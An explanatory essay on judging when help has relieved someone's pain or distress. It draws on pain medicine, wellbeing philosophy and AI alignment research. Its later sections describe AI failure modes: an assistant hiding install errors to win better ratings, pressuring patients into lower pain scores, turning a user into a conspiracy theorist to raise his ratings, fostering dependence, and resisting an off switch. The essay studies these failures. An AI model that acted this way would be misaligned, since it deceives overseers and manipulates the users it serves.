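# Pursuing goals defined over other people's inner states

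## What it means to aim at someone else's feelings

People often help others in order to change how they feel. Nurses give drugs so that patients hurt less, friends stay on the phone until a caller has calmed down, and software companies train assistants to leave their users satisfied. The goal in each case is an inner state, meaning how a person feels or judges their own condition, which the helper cannot observe. The helper has to infer from what the person says and does, and from what happens afterwards, whether the help has worked, whether to continue and when to stop. Research on such judgements comes from philosophy, pain medicine, economics and computer science.

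A nurse must decide whether to give more morphine to a patient who, the morning after an operation, rates her pain at 5 on the numeric rating scale (NRS), which runs from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst pain imaginable). In another case, a chatbot is talking at midnight with a man whose engagement has just ended. He was distraught at first, but after half an hour he types, "I feel a bit better, thanks." The chatbot could keep talking, suggest that he call a friend, or let him go to bed, and the right choice depends largely on whether he is comforted.

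A plumber fixing a dripping tap has an easier job. He can turn the tap off, lay a dry cloth in the basin and check it ten minutes later. If the cloth is still dry, he has fixed the tap, whatever its owner thinks. The new washer could fail next week, but anyone can reduce that doubt by checking again. The nurse can watch the patient's face, breathing and movements in bed, but she can't observe the pain itself. Asking again may even change the answer, if the patient has noticed that a 7 gets her morphine and a 5 does not. The man at midnight may have typed his thanks because he felt better, or because he is polite and it was late.

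### The parts of a completion judgement

A completion judgement is the helper's decision that the person has reached the intended relief, comfort or satisfaction. It has four parts: the target state the helper is trying to bring about, the evidence the helper can observe about that state, the threshold at which the helper counts the evidence as good enough, and the stopping rule that determines when help ends.

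| | Dripping tap | Surgical patient | Distressed user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target state | No leak | Pain she can live with | Less distress |
| Evidence | A cloth in the basin | Her score, her movements, her breathing | His words, whether he comes back |
| Threshold | Dry after ten minutes | NRS below 4 | He writes that he feels better |
| Stopping rule | Leave once the cloth stays dry | No more morphine below 4, or if she declines it, or if her breathing slows | Wind down once he feels better, or once a friend takes over |

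The threshold and the stopping rule are separate, though they are easy to confuse because "stop when the pain score is below 4" contains both. A nurse also stops when the patient refuses another dose, without concluding that the pain is gone.

A precise threshold can still be set in the wrong place. Guidelines for pain after surgery have advised giving painkillers at NRS scores above 3 or 4. *The Relation Between Patients' NRS Pain Scores and Their Desire for Additional Opioids* (2015) compared that advice with the wishes of 1,084 patients in an academic hospital on the day after their operations. A majority wanted more opioids, the family of drugs that includes morphine, only among patients who scored 8 or higher. Many patients with scores above 4 did not want more because they found their pain tolerable. They were in an acceptable state, meaning a level of symptoms that a person says they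 can live with, even if it is not zero. This study suggests that a patient who scores 5 probably does not want more morphine, even though they qualify for it under the guidelines.

### Too much help and too little

If the nurse gives her the dose anyway, whether that is overtreatment depends on which of two senses of the word is meant. Help is unwanted overtreatment when it continues or increases although the person does not want more. It is harmful overtreatment when the extra help does the person net harm. A dose that the patient would rather have skipped may do her no harm, and she may sleep, cough more easily and go home on time. Another patient may plead for a dose that would slow his breathing dangerously. The 2015 study concluded that the guidelines could lead to overtreatment of many patients, but it recorded what patients wanted and not what the drugs did to them, so the conclusion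 holds only for unwanted overtreatment.

Comfort can also go wrong in both ways. A man who asks a chatbot for one more reassurance at three in the morning wants each one he gets, but the tenth may still leave him worse off if he needs sleep.

Undertreatment means withholding or ending help while the person still needs it and would benefit. In *Postoperative Pain Following Eye Enucleation*, 19 of 24 patients who had an eye removed said they would have preferred more pain therapy than they received. This was probably undertreatment, but their answers show only that they wanted more therapy, not that they would have benefited from it.

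### Four targets

"Relief" can refer to at least four targets: how the person feels now, how they will remember the episode, whether they want more help, and how they judge the episode on later reflection. The man at midnight could feel calmer, remember the conversation with embarrassment next week, still want to keep talking, and decide a year later that the conversation kept him from ringing his brother.

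Economists have tended to use people's choices to infer how good an outcome is for them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, argued that choices are a poor guide to feelings. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and is as willing to use that toaster as the other. Anyone who judged his welfare by his choices would conclude that the shocks did him no harm.

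People with ordinary memories also misjudge past pain, and more predictably. Kahneman and his co-authors measure the total pain of an episode by integrating its intensity over time. Ten minutes at an intensity of 6 total 60, and two more minutes at 2 bring the total to 64. Remembered pain, however, is close to the average of the worst and last moments, and the length of the episode hardly matters. It would be about 6 for the ten-minute episode and (6 + 2)/2 = 4 for the twelve-minute one, so the episode with more total pain leaves the less painful memory.

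Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) with 682 outpatients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients reported their pain every minute and did not know which group they were in. Those given the extra time reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and about the same peak pain. Afterwards, they rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-centimetre line).

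The effect is modest, but it means the doctor must choose between removing the instrument at once to improve how the patient feels now and leaving it in to improve the memory. A practical reason to favor the memory is that a patient with a milder one may be more willing to come back for the next examination. In the trial, 53% of the patients with the added interval returned, compared with 48% of the others. Chance could explain that difference, although it became barely statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for medical history and findings. Memories also change over time, and *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the influence of the peak and the ending weakens after about three to seven weeks.

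Asking people to choose does not get around the problem. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. Afterwards they chose which episode to repeat. Kahneman and colleagues report that people in such experiments generally choose the episode they remember as better, even when it involved more pain.

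The wish for more help is different again. In *Desire to Receive More Pain Treatment*, Komann, Baumbach and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 79,996 surgical patients in a German and Austrian registry. Overall, 10.7% wished for more treatment, and the share rose from about 2% among those whose worst pain was between 0 and 2 to 38.5% among those whose worst pain was 10. The registry paired the wish with the worst pain, and someone whose pain reached 10 during the night and 3 by breakfast can sensibly want nothing more, so the 38.5% does not mean that most people in agony turn down relief. After adjustment for pain and many other factors, patients who felt fully involved in decisions about their treatment were less than half as likely to want more of it as other patients. *Adults' experiences of perioperative opioid use* found the same pattern in a far smaller group. It also found that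 39% of patients had got half relief or less, while only 20% wanted more treatment. The median satisfaction score was 9, so a hospital that looked only at satisfaction would see little wrong.

Women in childbirth can ask for pain relief, get it, and still be disappointed with the birth afterwards. Kannan, Jamison and Datta (2001), in *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth*, followed 47 women who had planned to do without pain relief. During labour, 24 of them asked for an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body. These women reported much less pain than the 23 who kept to the plan, yet 88% of them were less satisfied with the birth. Kannan and colleagues suggest several reasons, including worry about the baby, a sense of having failed, and longer labours. The women were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so a long, hard labour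 could have led to both the request and the disappointment. A woman can also be disappointed with her labour and still be glad she had the epidural. But the figures do show that satisfaction with the birth can't be inferred from a pain score.

### Why the target depends on a view of wellbeing

No measurement can settle which of these targets a helper should pursue, because that depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Kahneman and his co-authors accept this and limit their analysis to situations where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard views. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as knowledge or friendship,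 make a life better whatever the person feels about them. The AI Safety Book's *Wellbeing* offers the same three readings of what it would mean for an AI system to improve its users' wellbeing.

A hedonist will care about the feeling now, added up over a lifetime, and about memories only so far as they please or hurt. Most desire theorists give priority to what a person wants for their life as a whole, or would want if fully informed, which comes close to the considered view later. A case devised by the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests why it would be unwise to simply count satisfied desires, including the wish for more help. Suppose a drug gives you no pleasure, but you wake each morning with a strong desire for it and suffer severely if you go without. The supply is free and endless. If satisfying more desires makes a life better, taking up the drug improves yours, a conclusion most desire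 theorists want to avoid. The case matters for any helper that can create a demand for its own help.

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*. He describes a machine that could give you any experience you desired. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another said they would not plug in for life. If feelings were all that counted, the machine would be the better choice, so the refusals suggest that something else counts too.

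De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, replies that the refusals to plug in may come from attachment to the life one already has. In his reversed version of the story, people learn that their present life is the simulation and are given the chance to unplug. If contact with reality were what they cared about, they should want to leave, but their answers suggest a bias toward the status quo. *Experience machine experiments* credits Basil Smith with the rejoinder that people who stay may be protecting their relationships, and that this is not a bias. De Brigard's reply weakens Nozick's argument by showing that a popular piece of evidence against hedonism has a second explanation, but it does not show that hedonism is true.

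The dispute seldom matters much for the surgical patient, since pain is bad on all three views, but it matters more when the goal is comfort. Suppose the chatbot tells the man that his fiancée will certainly come back, and he believes it and sleeps well. A hedonist has to call that a success unless the truth hurts him more later. But he wanted her back, or at least to know where he stood, and he has neither. The choice between comforting users and telling them the truth will come up often for a language model trained on their feelings.

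Knowing what is good for someone is not enough to determine what we may do to them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can believe that some things benefit people who do not want them and still believe that nobody may impose those things. A patient's refusal can therefore end treatment even when more of it would help her.

### What the evidence can show

Helpers and researchers draw on five sorts of evidence. Self-report is what a person says or scores about their own inner state. It can in principle reach all four targets, because one can ask about the present, the past, the wish and the verdict, but the answers are noisy and biased. Behaviour, such as taking the tablet or staying in the conversation, is plentiful but ambiguous, as the man with the toasters shows. Bodily signals are physical signs of emotion, such as facial expressions. Kahneman and colleagues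 accept that these correlate imperfectly with what people report, and propose relying on what the measures have in common.

Observer ratings are estimates of someone's inner state by another person or a machine. In an earlier colonoscopy study, doctors' and patients' ratings of discomfort had a correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ordering. Yet *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* reports that clinicians' ratings were too low. Both findings can hold, because a doctor who always guesses two points too low still ranks patients correctly but, with a threshold of 4, stops too early for some of them. Later outcomes, such as whether the patient returns or the user sleeps, come too late for the decision at hand and have many causes, but they can show that a stopping rule keeps failing.

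Different kinds of study use this evidence in different ways. Formal models can show what a helper should do if reports relate to feelings in some assumed way, but not that the assumption holds. Measurement studies compare reports, facial expressions and observers' judgements with one another, but never with the feeling itself. Hospital records cover very large numbers of real patients, but patients in more pain tend to get more drugs, which makes the drugs look worse than they are. Clinical trials avoid that problem by assigning treatment rules at random, and can show which rule leaves patients better off on the outcomes the researchers chose to record. Similarly, field experiments on social media feeds can show whether ranking posts by what users say they value, rather than by what they click, changes what users later report. In experiments on language models, researchers can specify in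 advance what a simulated user feels and check the model's completion judgement against that specification, which they cannot do with real patients. But the simulated user is itself a language model, so only studies of people can show whether people would feel the same in its place.

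## Formal models of pursuing someone else's satisfaction

A nurse who cannot observe her patient's pain can still work out how sure she should be before she stops treating it. Let p be the chance that the patient still needs another dose. Let B be the net benefit of the dose if she needs it, and H the net harm if she does not. On average the dose brings a gain of pB and a loss of (1 − p)H, so it is worth giving when

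pB > (1 − p)H, or equivalently p > H/(B + H).

With B = 4 and H = 1 the threshold is 0.2, and the nurse should sometimes give the dose even if she thinks the patient is probably comfortable. If an unneeded dose does as much harm as a needed one does good, so that H is also 4, the threshold rises to 0.5.

Pauker and Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* They used it to decide when a doctor should treat a disease that the patient may not have. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

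The formula is easy to misuse. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the probability and the benefit have to be independent. Doctors who define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent count that outcome twice. A helper makes the same mistake if "still needs help" just means "would benefit a lot from more help", because p then already includes the size of the benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues also add a weight for the patient's values, so a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much, relative to the illness, has a threshold twice as high. Two patients with the same pain and the same odds can therefore rightly get different care.

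### Asking until the answer is low enough

In practice a helper may stop at a certain score instead of estimating p. Suppose a man's pain is 6 out of 10. Whenever an assistant asks, he answers 6 plus a normally distributed random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 1.5. The errors are independent, and the assistant stops at the first report of 3 or less.

A report of 3 is two standard deviations below the pain he feels, so a single question has about a 2% chance of making the assistant stop wrongly. Over ten questions, the chance rises to 1 − 0.977¹⁰, or about 21%. If the assistant keeps asking until he reports a low number, it will eventually get one even if his pain never changes.

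The trouble is that the assistant ignores his earlier answers. Suppose it knew that he was either at 6 and needed help or at 2 and did not, with even odds to begin with. A single report of 3 would bring the chance that he needs help down to 14%, below the 0.2 threshold, and stopping would be right. But if he had answered 6 a moment earlier, the two answers together would put the chance at about 86%, and the assistant should carry on. (If he had a dose between the two questions, the older answer would count for less.)

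Under the same rule, a woman who is content at 5 has only a 9% chance of reporting 3 or less each time she is asked. If further treatment leaves her at 5, she will get about ten unwanted rounds on average before she happens to report a low number and treatment stops.

Better measurement makes this worse. If the assistant averages four answers before deciding, the man's risk of a false stop falls to about 3 in 100,000, but the woman's chance of release at each decision falls from 9% to 0.4%, because only random error was getting her out. Many of the surgical patients in the 2015 study who scored above 4 and wanted no more opioids were in her position. Asking whether they wanted more would have helped them, unlike a more precise score.

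### Three ways to get a better report

Suppose a designer gives the assistant a reward, a number that training pushes the system to increase, which rises as the patient's pain score falls. The patient hurts because her dressing is too tight. The assistant could send someone to loosen it, or arrange for more morphine, which would reduce her pain but leave the dressing tight. It could also mention that patients who score below 4 go home today, and she might then say 3 while hurting as much as before.

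The reported score is x + b + e, where x is the feeling, b is any steady pressure on the answer and e is random error. Loosening the dressing and giving morphine both lower x, while the remark about going home lowers b. All three earn the same reward if they lower the score by the same amount, but the remark takes the least effort.

The designer can't solve this by allowing only actions that fix the cause, because other actions can be useful too. An anaesthetic is meant to change the feeling directly. A nurse can usefully change only the answer by explaining to a man who has scored his sore throat 10 that 10 means the worst pain imaginable.

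### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

Researchers debated rewards of this kind long before they trained chatbots. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed starting with simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build that recognition into far more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the machines' actions and unhappiness would discourage them.

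One of Hibbard's slides, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, lists some safeguards. The machine should not maximise a single average of human happiness, and it should get no reward for killing unhappy people. It should value everyone, as a mother values every child, and leave people alone when they want that. The last safeguard is a stopping rule that depends on what people want rather than on how happy they look.

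Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, disputed Hibbard's approach in a December 2002 mailing-list post, *Re: FAI and SSSM*. He made his best-known objection in a later book chapter, where he asked whether the machine's network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face, and whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accused him of caring more about dramatic effect than truth. Hibbard said that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human ones.

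Hibbard was right about that, but the objection does not depend on the network making such a crude mistake. Yudkowsky restated the objection in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). In this version, the AI at first makes real people smile, and its designers take this as evidence that the method works. It fails later, when it is capable enough to produce the rewarded signal in ways that nobody tested. A recogniser that does well on ordinary faces may still go wrong on one input in a billion, and a powerful system searching for the highest score will find that input. Even a recogniser that never mistook a picture for a person would still reward a machine for keeping real people smiling on drugs.

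### When the help changes what people want

A system could also change people themselves while their reports remain honest. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's evaluations depend on their "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state.

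In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob, whose ratings are always sincere, does not want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is better than leaving him alone. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will therefore convert him if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

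Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count, and they find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Who evaluates | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | People stay tied to views they might have outgrown |
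| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system may still push them off that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | There is often nothing useful left to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Harm that comes later does not count |
| Privileged reward | One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose that version |
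| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Inaction is often the only option |

Initial reward gives a therapy chatbot no credit for winning the user over later, but it may not be the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Charlie who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the designers record his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences may go on encouraging these thoughts, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

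Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. The paper considers a simple class of cases in which the person has two possible states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. It proves that if changing the person raises the average reward per round, a system with a long enough horizon will do it, because a small gain in every round eventually outweighs any one-off loss. This favours short horizons, but some harmful influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not.

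The danger for the man at midnight is that he becomes unable to fall asleep without the chatbot. He would be sincerely grateful for it every night, much like the person in Parfit's case who wakes up wanting the drug. Each of those nights would count as a success under a real-time reward. ParetoUD would rule out this dependence if any version of him would have been better off without the chatbot, but it might forbid the first conversation for the same reason.

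### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Companies train many language models on ratings from people who often see only part of what the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what a system learns from such ratings. In their model, the rater sees some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer whatever seems best under that belief. Training then rewards the system for how good its work looks to the rater.

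In one example, an AI assistant installs software while a person reads the log. The assistant can run a command that hides error messages. When the log shows no error, the reader can't tell whether the assistant skipped the step or tried it, failed and hid the failure. If the reader isn't suspicious enough, the assistant gets the best ratings by hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues define two ways such training can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system gets better ratings while the rater overestimates its performance more. In overjustification, the system makes the rater underestimate it less, but does worse work as a result. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole hour with an adviser explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that a system whose behaviour is optimal according to the ratings, but not in fact, must show at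 least one of these faults compared with truly optimal behaviour. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and no randomness in how events produce observations.

Both faults could occur in a chatbot whose evaluators read transcripts but never learn how the user slept. It could inflate its apparent performance by nudging users to thank it before they leave, or overjustify by repeatedly asking an exhausted user how he feels so that the transcript shows him improving.

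Telling the learning system what the rater could and could not see helps, but it may not be enough. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the reader whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the ratings can be used to work out only the average value of the two outcomes. If the reader thinks them equally likely, values of 5 and 5 fit the ratings as well as 0 and 10. Lang and colleagues tried giving the system this information in four small simulations where standard training had failed. It produced the best behaviour in three of them, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

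### Uncertainty as a reason to ask

Another approach is to design a system that is unsure what the person wants and has a reason to find out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a person and a robot. Such a game is now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what she wants, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possibility. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the robot learns what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it.

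In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot can then make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of either. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that took this choice at face value would infer that she probably much prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot understands the hint, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 on the robot's. A patient gives a similar hint when she says, "It's a 5, but I'd rather sleep," and an assistant that uses only the number will miss it.

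In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers let the robot choose between acting without asking, switching itself off, and proposing the action so that the person can stop it. Their result fits the dosing example. If B = 4, H = 1 and p = 0.5, giving the dose without asking is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 on average, and stopping is worth 0. Asking a patient who always answers correctly is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 on average, because she accepts the dose only when she needs it.

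The gain from asking is therefore 0.5. In general it is the smaller of pB and (1 − p)H, and it is largest when p equals the threshold H/(B + H), where acting and not acting have equal expected value. Asking is also a burden, especially if it means waking someone. If that burden is 0.4, asking is worthwhile only when p lies between 0.1 and 0.6. Below 0.1 the nurse should let the patient sleep, and above 0.6 she should give the dose without asking. Pauker and Kassirer derived a similar pair of limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

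### What asking needs in order to work

An assistant that is certain what a person wants has no reason to ask. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that a robot with this certainty will defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for people of limited rationality, to whom the robot defers only if it is uncertain.

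Asking is also worthwhile only if the person usually answers correctly. In the dosing example, if the patient gives the wrong answer with probability q, asking is worth 2 − 2.5q, so it is better than giving the dose without asking only when q is below 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. A delirious patient presents a similar problem, though a confident assistant could use the same argument to overrule anyone it judged to be confused.

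Even a clear-headed person's answers may predict their choices poorly. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Features that the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the seven qualities. Information about the individual improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of everyone pooled together improved them by 1.11. An assistant that relies on either stated priorities or ratings alone will sometimes be wrong about what people want, though the study doesn't show which of the two is closer.

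An assistant's behavior in these models also depends on what each side knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an assistant with private information may do best to avoid being switched off, even by a perfectly rational person. Letting the two communicate a little can make the assistant defer less. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) finds that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may still have reason to limit what she sees. If she makes more mistakes when she has all the facts, it may withhold some to make her decision easier. If she acts on immediate results, it may hide something to learn her preferences from what she does next. This second reason disappears if she can tell the assistant what she wants.

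The original assistance game also assumes that the person's wants stay fixed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) allow those wants to change from round to round, as long as the whole sequence is set before the game begins. They give the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. Over a long game, the person and the assistant together earn, on average, at least about 63% of what the best fixed plan would have earned.

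The guarantee does not cover wants that change in response to the interaction, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove a limit for those. Suppose there are three possible wants and the person has only two signals. An opponent who watches the game can always choose a want that the person and the assistant will get right at most half the time. The best fixed plan would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so they fall short of it by at least one success in every six rounds, however long they play. This is a worst case, because people's feelings are not chosen to defeat the assistant. But the guarantee still excludes someone who wants more reassurance each time he gets some.

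Computation is a further obstacle. Earlier assistance games had about ten reward parameters or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in a Minecraft-like building game. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), full planning is still too slow to run during an interaction. The paper gives an exact solution for problems where one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. Asking "Do you want another dose?" may resolve it, but the answer to "Are you feeling better?" often leaves some uncertainty.

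### What a proof can settle

A single invented case can refute a general claim. Bob's case shows that a system can maximise a person's sincere satisfaction and still do what that person asked it not to do. No survey could overturn that, but finding out how often real systems behave this way would require data.

The figure of 21% for ten questions, by contrast, assumes that each answer has its own independent error. If the man at 6 makes one error and repeats it, perhaps because he remembers his last answer, ten questions carry the same 2% risk as one, and averaging his answers does not reduce the error. Only measurements of real patients can show which figure is closer to the truth.

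The mathematics also can't show whether an influence is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe an influence that most people would welcome. For example, every number in the model would stay the same if Bob's system coaxed him into physiotherapy, which he dreads at first and later values, instead of showing him conspiracy theories.

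## How reliable people's reports of their own feelings are

The risk of stopping too soon depends partly on how much a person's answers vary while the feeling stays the same. The earlier example of a man whose pain stays at 6 assumed that his answers vary with an SD of 1.5. Researchers can measure this variation, and they call a report reliable if the same state keeps producing the same answer. A reliable report can still be wrong, as when a patient says 4 every time so that he can go home. A report is valid if it tracks the state that the question asks about. Two people's reports are comparable if a 6 from one means the same as a 6 from the other. An assistant that applies one threshold to everybody relies on their reports being comparable.

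### Pain after surgery

*Utility of unidimensional and functional pain assessment tools in adult postoperative patients* (Baamer, Iqbal and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 31 studies with 12,498 participants. In one study, 22 patients whose pain had hardly changed marked it twice on a line running from no pain to very severe pain. Agreement between the two marks was 0.79, where 1 is perfect, but with so few patients the true figure could be from 0.49 to 0.91. Another study tested the numerical rating scale over 24 hours and found agreement between 0.80 and 0.94, lowest among patients with mild cognitive impairment. Baamer and colleagues rate all this evidence as low-quality.

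These figures allow a rough check on the example of the man at 6. If patients' scores have an SD of 2.5 and a reliability of r, the random error in one answer has an SD of 2.5 × √(1 − r). With r = 0.79, the error SD is about 1.15, and his risk of a false stop over ten independent questions falls from 21% to about 4%. The risk would be 38% with r = 0.49 and almost zero with r = 0.91. This evidence is not yet enough to tell whether random error is a serious problem for stopping rules after surgery.

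Validity is harder to test because pain can't be measured directly, so most researchers compare one scale with another. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Cut-off points between pain intensities of the postoperative pain*, asked 180 Korean patients in a recovery room to rate their pain with a mark on a line, a number, a drawing of a face and a word. Agreement among the line, the number and the face was high, from 0.84 to 0.95, but each patient gave all the answers in one sitting, and someone who exaggerates on one scale will probably exaggerate on the next.

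The same patients provide a tougher test, because staff gave painkillers on request rather than at a certain score. In pairs of one patient who asked for a painkiller and one who did not, the one who asked had the higher NRS score about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Patients' one-word ratings (none, mild, moderate or severe) did slightly better, at 72%. Neither should be expected to reach 100%, because wanting a drug is different from being in pain. The pattern is clearer across a whole group. In a study that Baamer and colleagues reviewed, 4% of patients who scored 30 or less out of 100 after abdominal surgery wanted more pain relief, compared with 43% of those who scored between 31 and 70 and 80% of those who scored higher.

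Self-reports are least reliable for comparing one person's feelings with another's. In the Korean study, patients who called their pain mild rated it anywhere from 0 to 8, and those who called it severe rated it from 5 to 10, so one patient's mild pain can get a higher number than another's severe pain.

Pain scores are hard to interpret partly because the top of the scale varies. A 10 means "excruciating" in one of the reviewed studies and "worst pain imaginable" in others, and people differ in what they can imagine. *Measurement of acute postoperative pain intensity in orthopedic trials* (2024) adds that past experience and coping skills also influence the score. To find out what the numbers meant to patients, Griffin, Antoniak and colleagues (2020) asked 149 of them to imagine painful events and score them, in *Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain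 Patients*. According to the editorial *Advances in the Biology and Medicine of Pain*, the study found that a score could not be reliably interpreted as a measure of one person's pain at one moment.

### How patients choose a number

Patients sometimes deliberately give a pain score that differs from what they feel. In *Postoperative patients' perspectives on rating pain*, Kalkman, Vervoort and colleagues (2016) interviewed 27 patients the day after surgery about how they chose their scores. Patients first settled on a number privately, then considered the consequences of reporting it before they told the nurse. A high score might lead to painkillers, which some wanted and others did not, and the staff might judge them for it.

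This is the steady influence on the answer, written as b in the earlier formula. It raises the score of a patient who wants morphine and lowers the score of one who is afraid of it, so a hospital can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In a retest study, it would even look like reliability, because the patient expects the same consequences each time. Interviews with 27 people can show that patients make this adjustment, but not how many do so or by how many points. A nurse might reduce the effect by asking separately how much pain the patient has and whether she wants anything for it, which gives her less reason to put her request into the score.

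### Feeling better and feeling well enough

Even when people report their feelings honestly, a small change in their score may not mean much. In a study of joint replacements that Baamer and colleagues reviewed, a patient's pain rating on a 100 mm line had to move by about 15 mm to be distinguishable from measurement error. Patients counted their pain as improved when it fell by about 19 mm after a hip replacement and 23 mm after a knee replacement. In a study of several kinds of surgery, the smallest meaningful change was much lower, at 9.9 mm. If measurement error is as large for those patients, some of them will feel relief that is too small to distinguish from error in their ratings.

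The usual figure for a meaningful change in chronic pain comes from *Clinical importance of changes in chronic pain intensity* (2001), which pooled 2,724 people from ten trials of pregabalin, a drug for nerve pain and similar conditions. Participants scored their pain daily from 0 to 10 and, at the end, rated how much they had changed overall. A rating of "much improved" or better corresponded on average to a fall of about two points, or about 30%. The percentage was consistent across starting scores, so people who started with more pain needed a larger fall in points to reach it. A 30% fall is 1.2 points for someone who starts at 4 and 2.7 points for someone who starts at 9.

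There are two reasons not to apply this figure to surgical patients. First, the question about overall change covers more than pain relief, as *Clinical important improvement of chronic pain patients in randomized controlled trials* points out. Second, surgical patients seem to need a larger drop in pain than chronic pain patients do before they describe their relief in the same words. In a study of 150 surgical patients, pain fell by an average of 35% among those who called their relief "minimal", 67% among those who called it "moderate", 70% for "much" and 94% for "complete".

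A large improvement also doesn't mean that the person has had enough help. A patient who goes from 9 to 6 has improved by a third and may still be miserable. Rheumatologists therefore also use a formal threshold for an acceptable state, called the patient acceptable symptom state. To estimate it, French rheumatologists prescribed an anti-inflammatory drug to outpatients with arthritis and asked them four weeks later whether their current state was satisfactory, considering their daily activities, pain and physical limitations. Of the 914 patients with arthritis of the knee who came back, 58% said yes. The researchers set the threshold at a pain score of about 32 out of 100, because three quarters of these satisfied patients scored at or below it.

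About a quarter of the dissatisfied patients were also below that threshold. An assistant that stopped helping everyone under 32 would have released about 490 of the 914 patients, and roughly a fifth of those released would have been dissatisfied. It would have kept treating about 420, although three in ten of them were already satisfied. The assistant would have done better using the yes-or-no question, which the researchers needed to find the threshold at all, than using the threshold.

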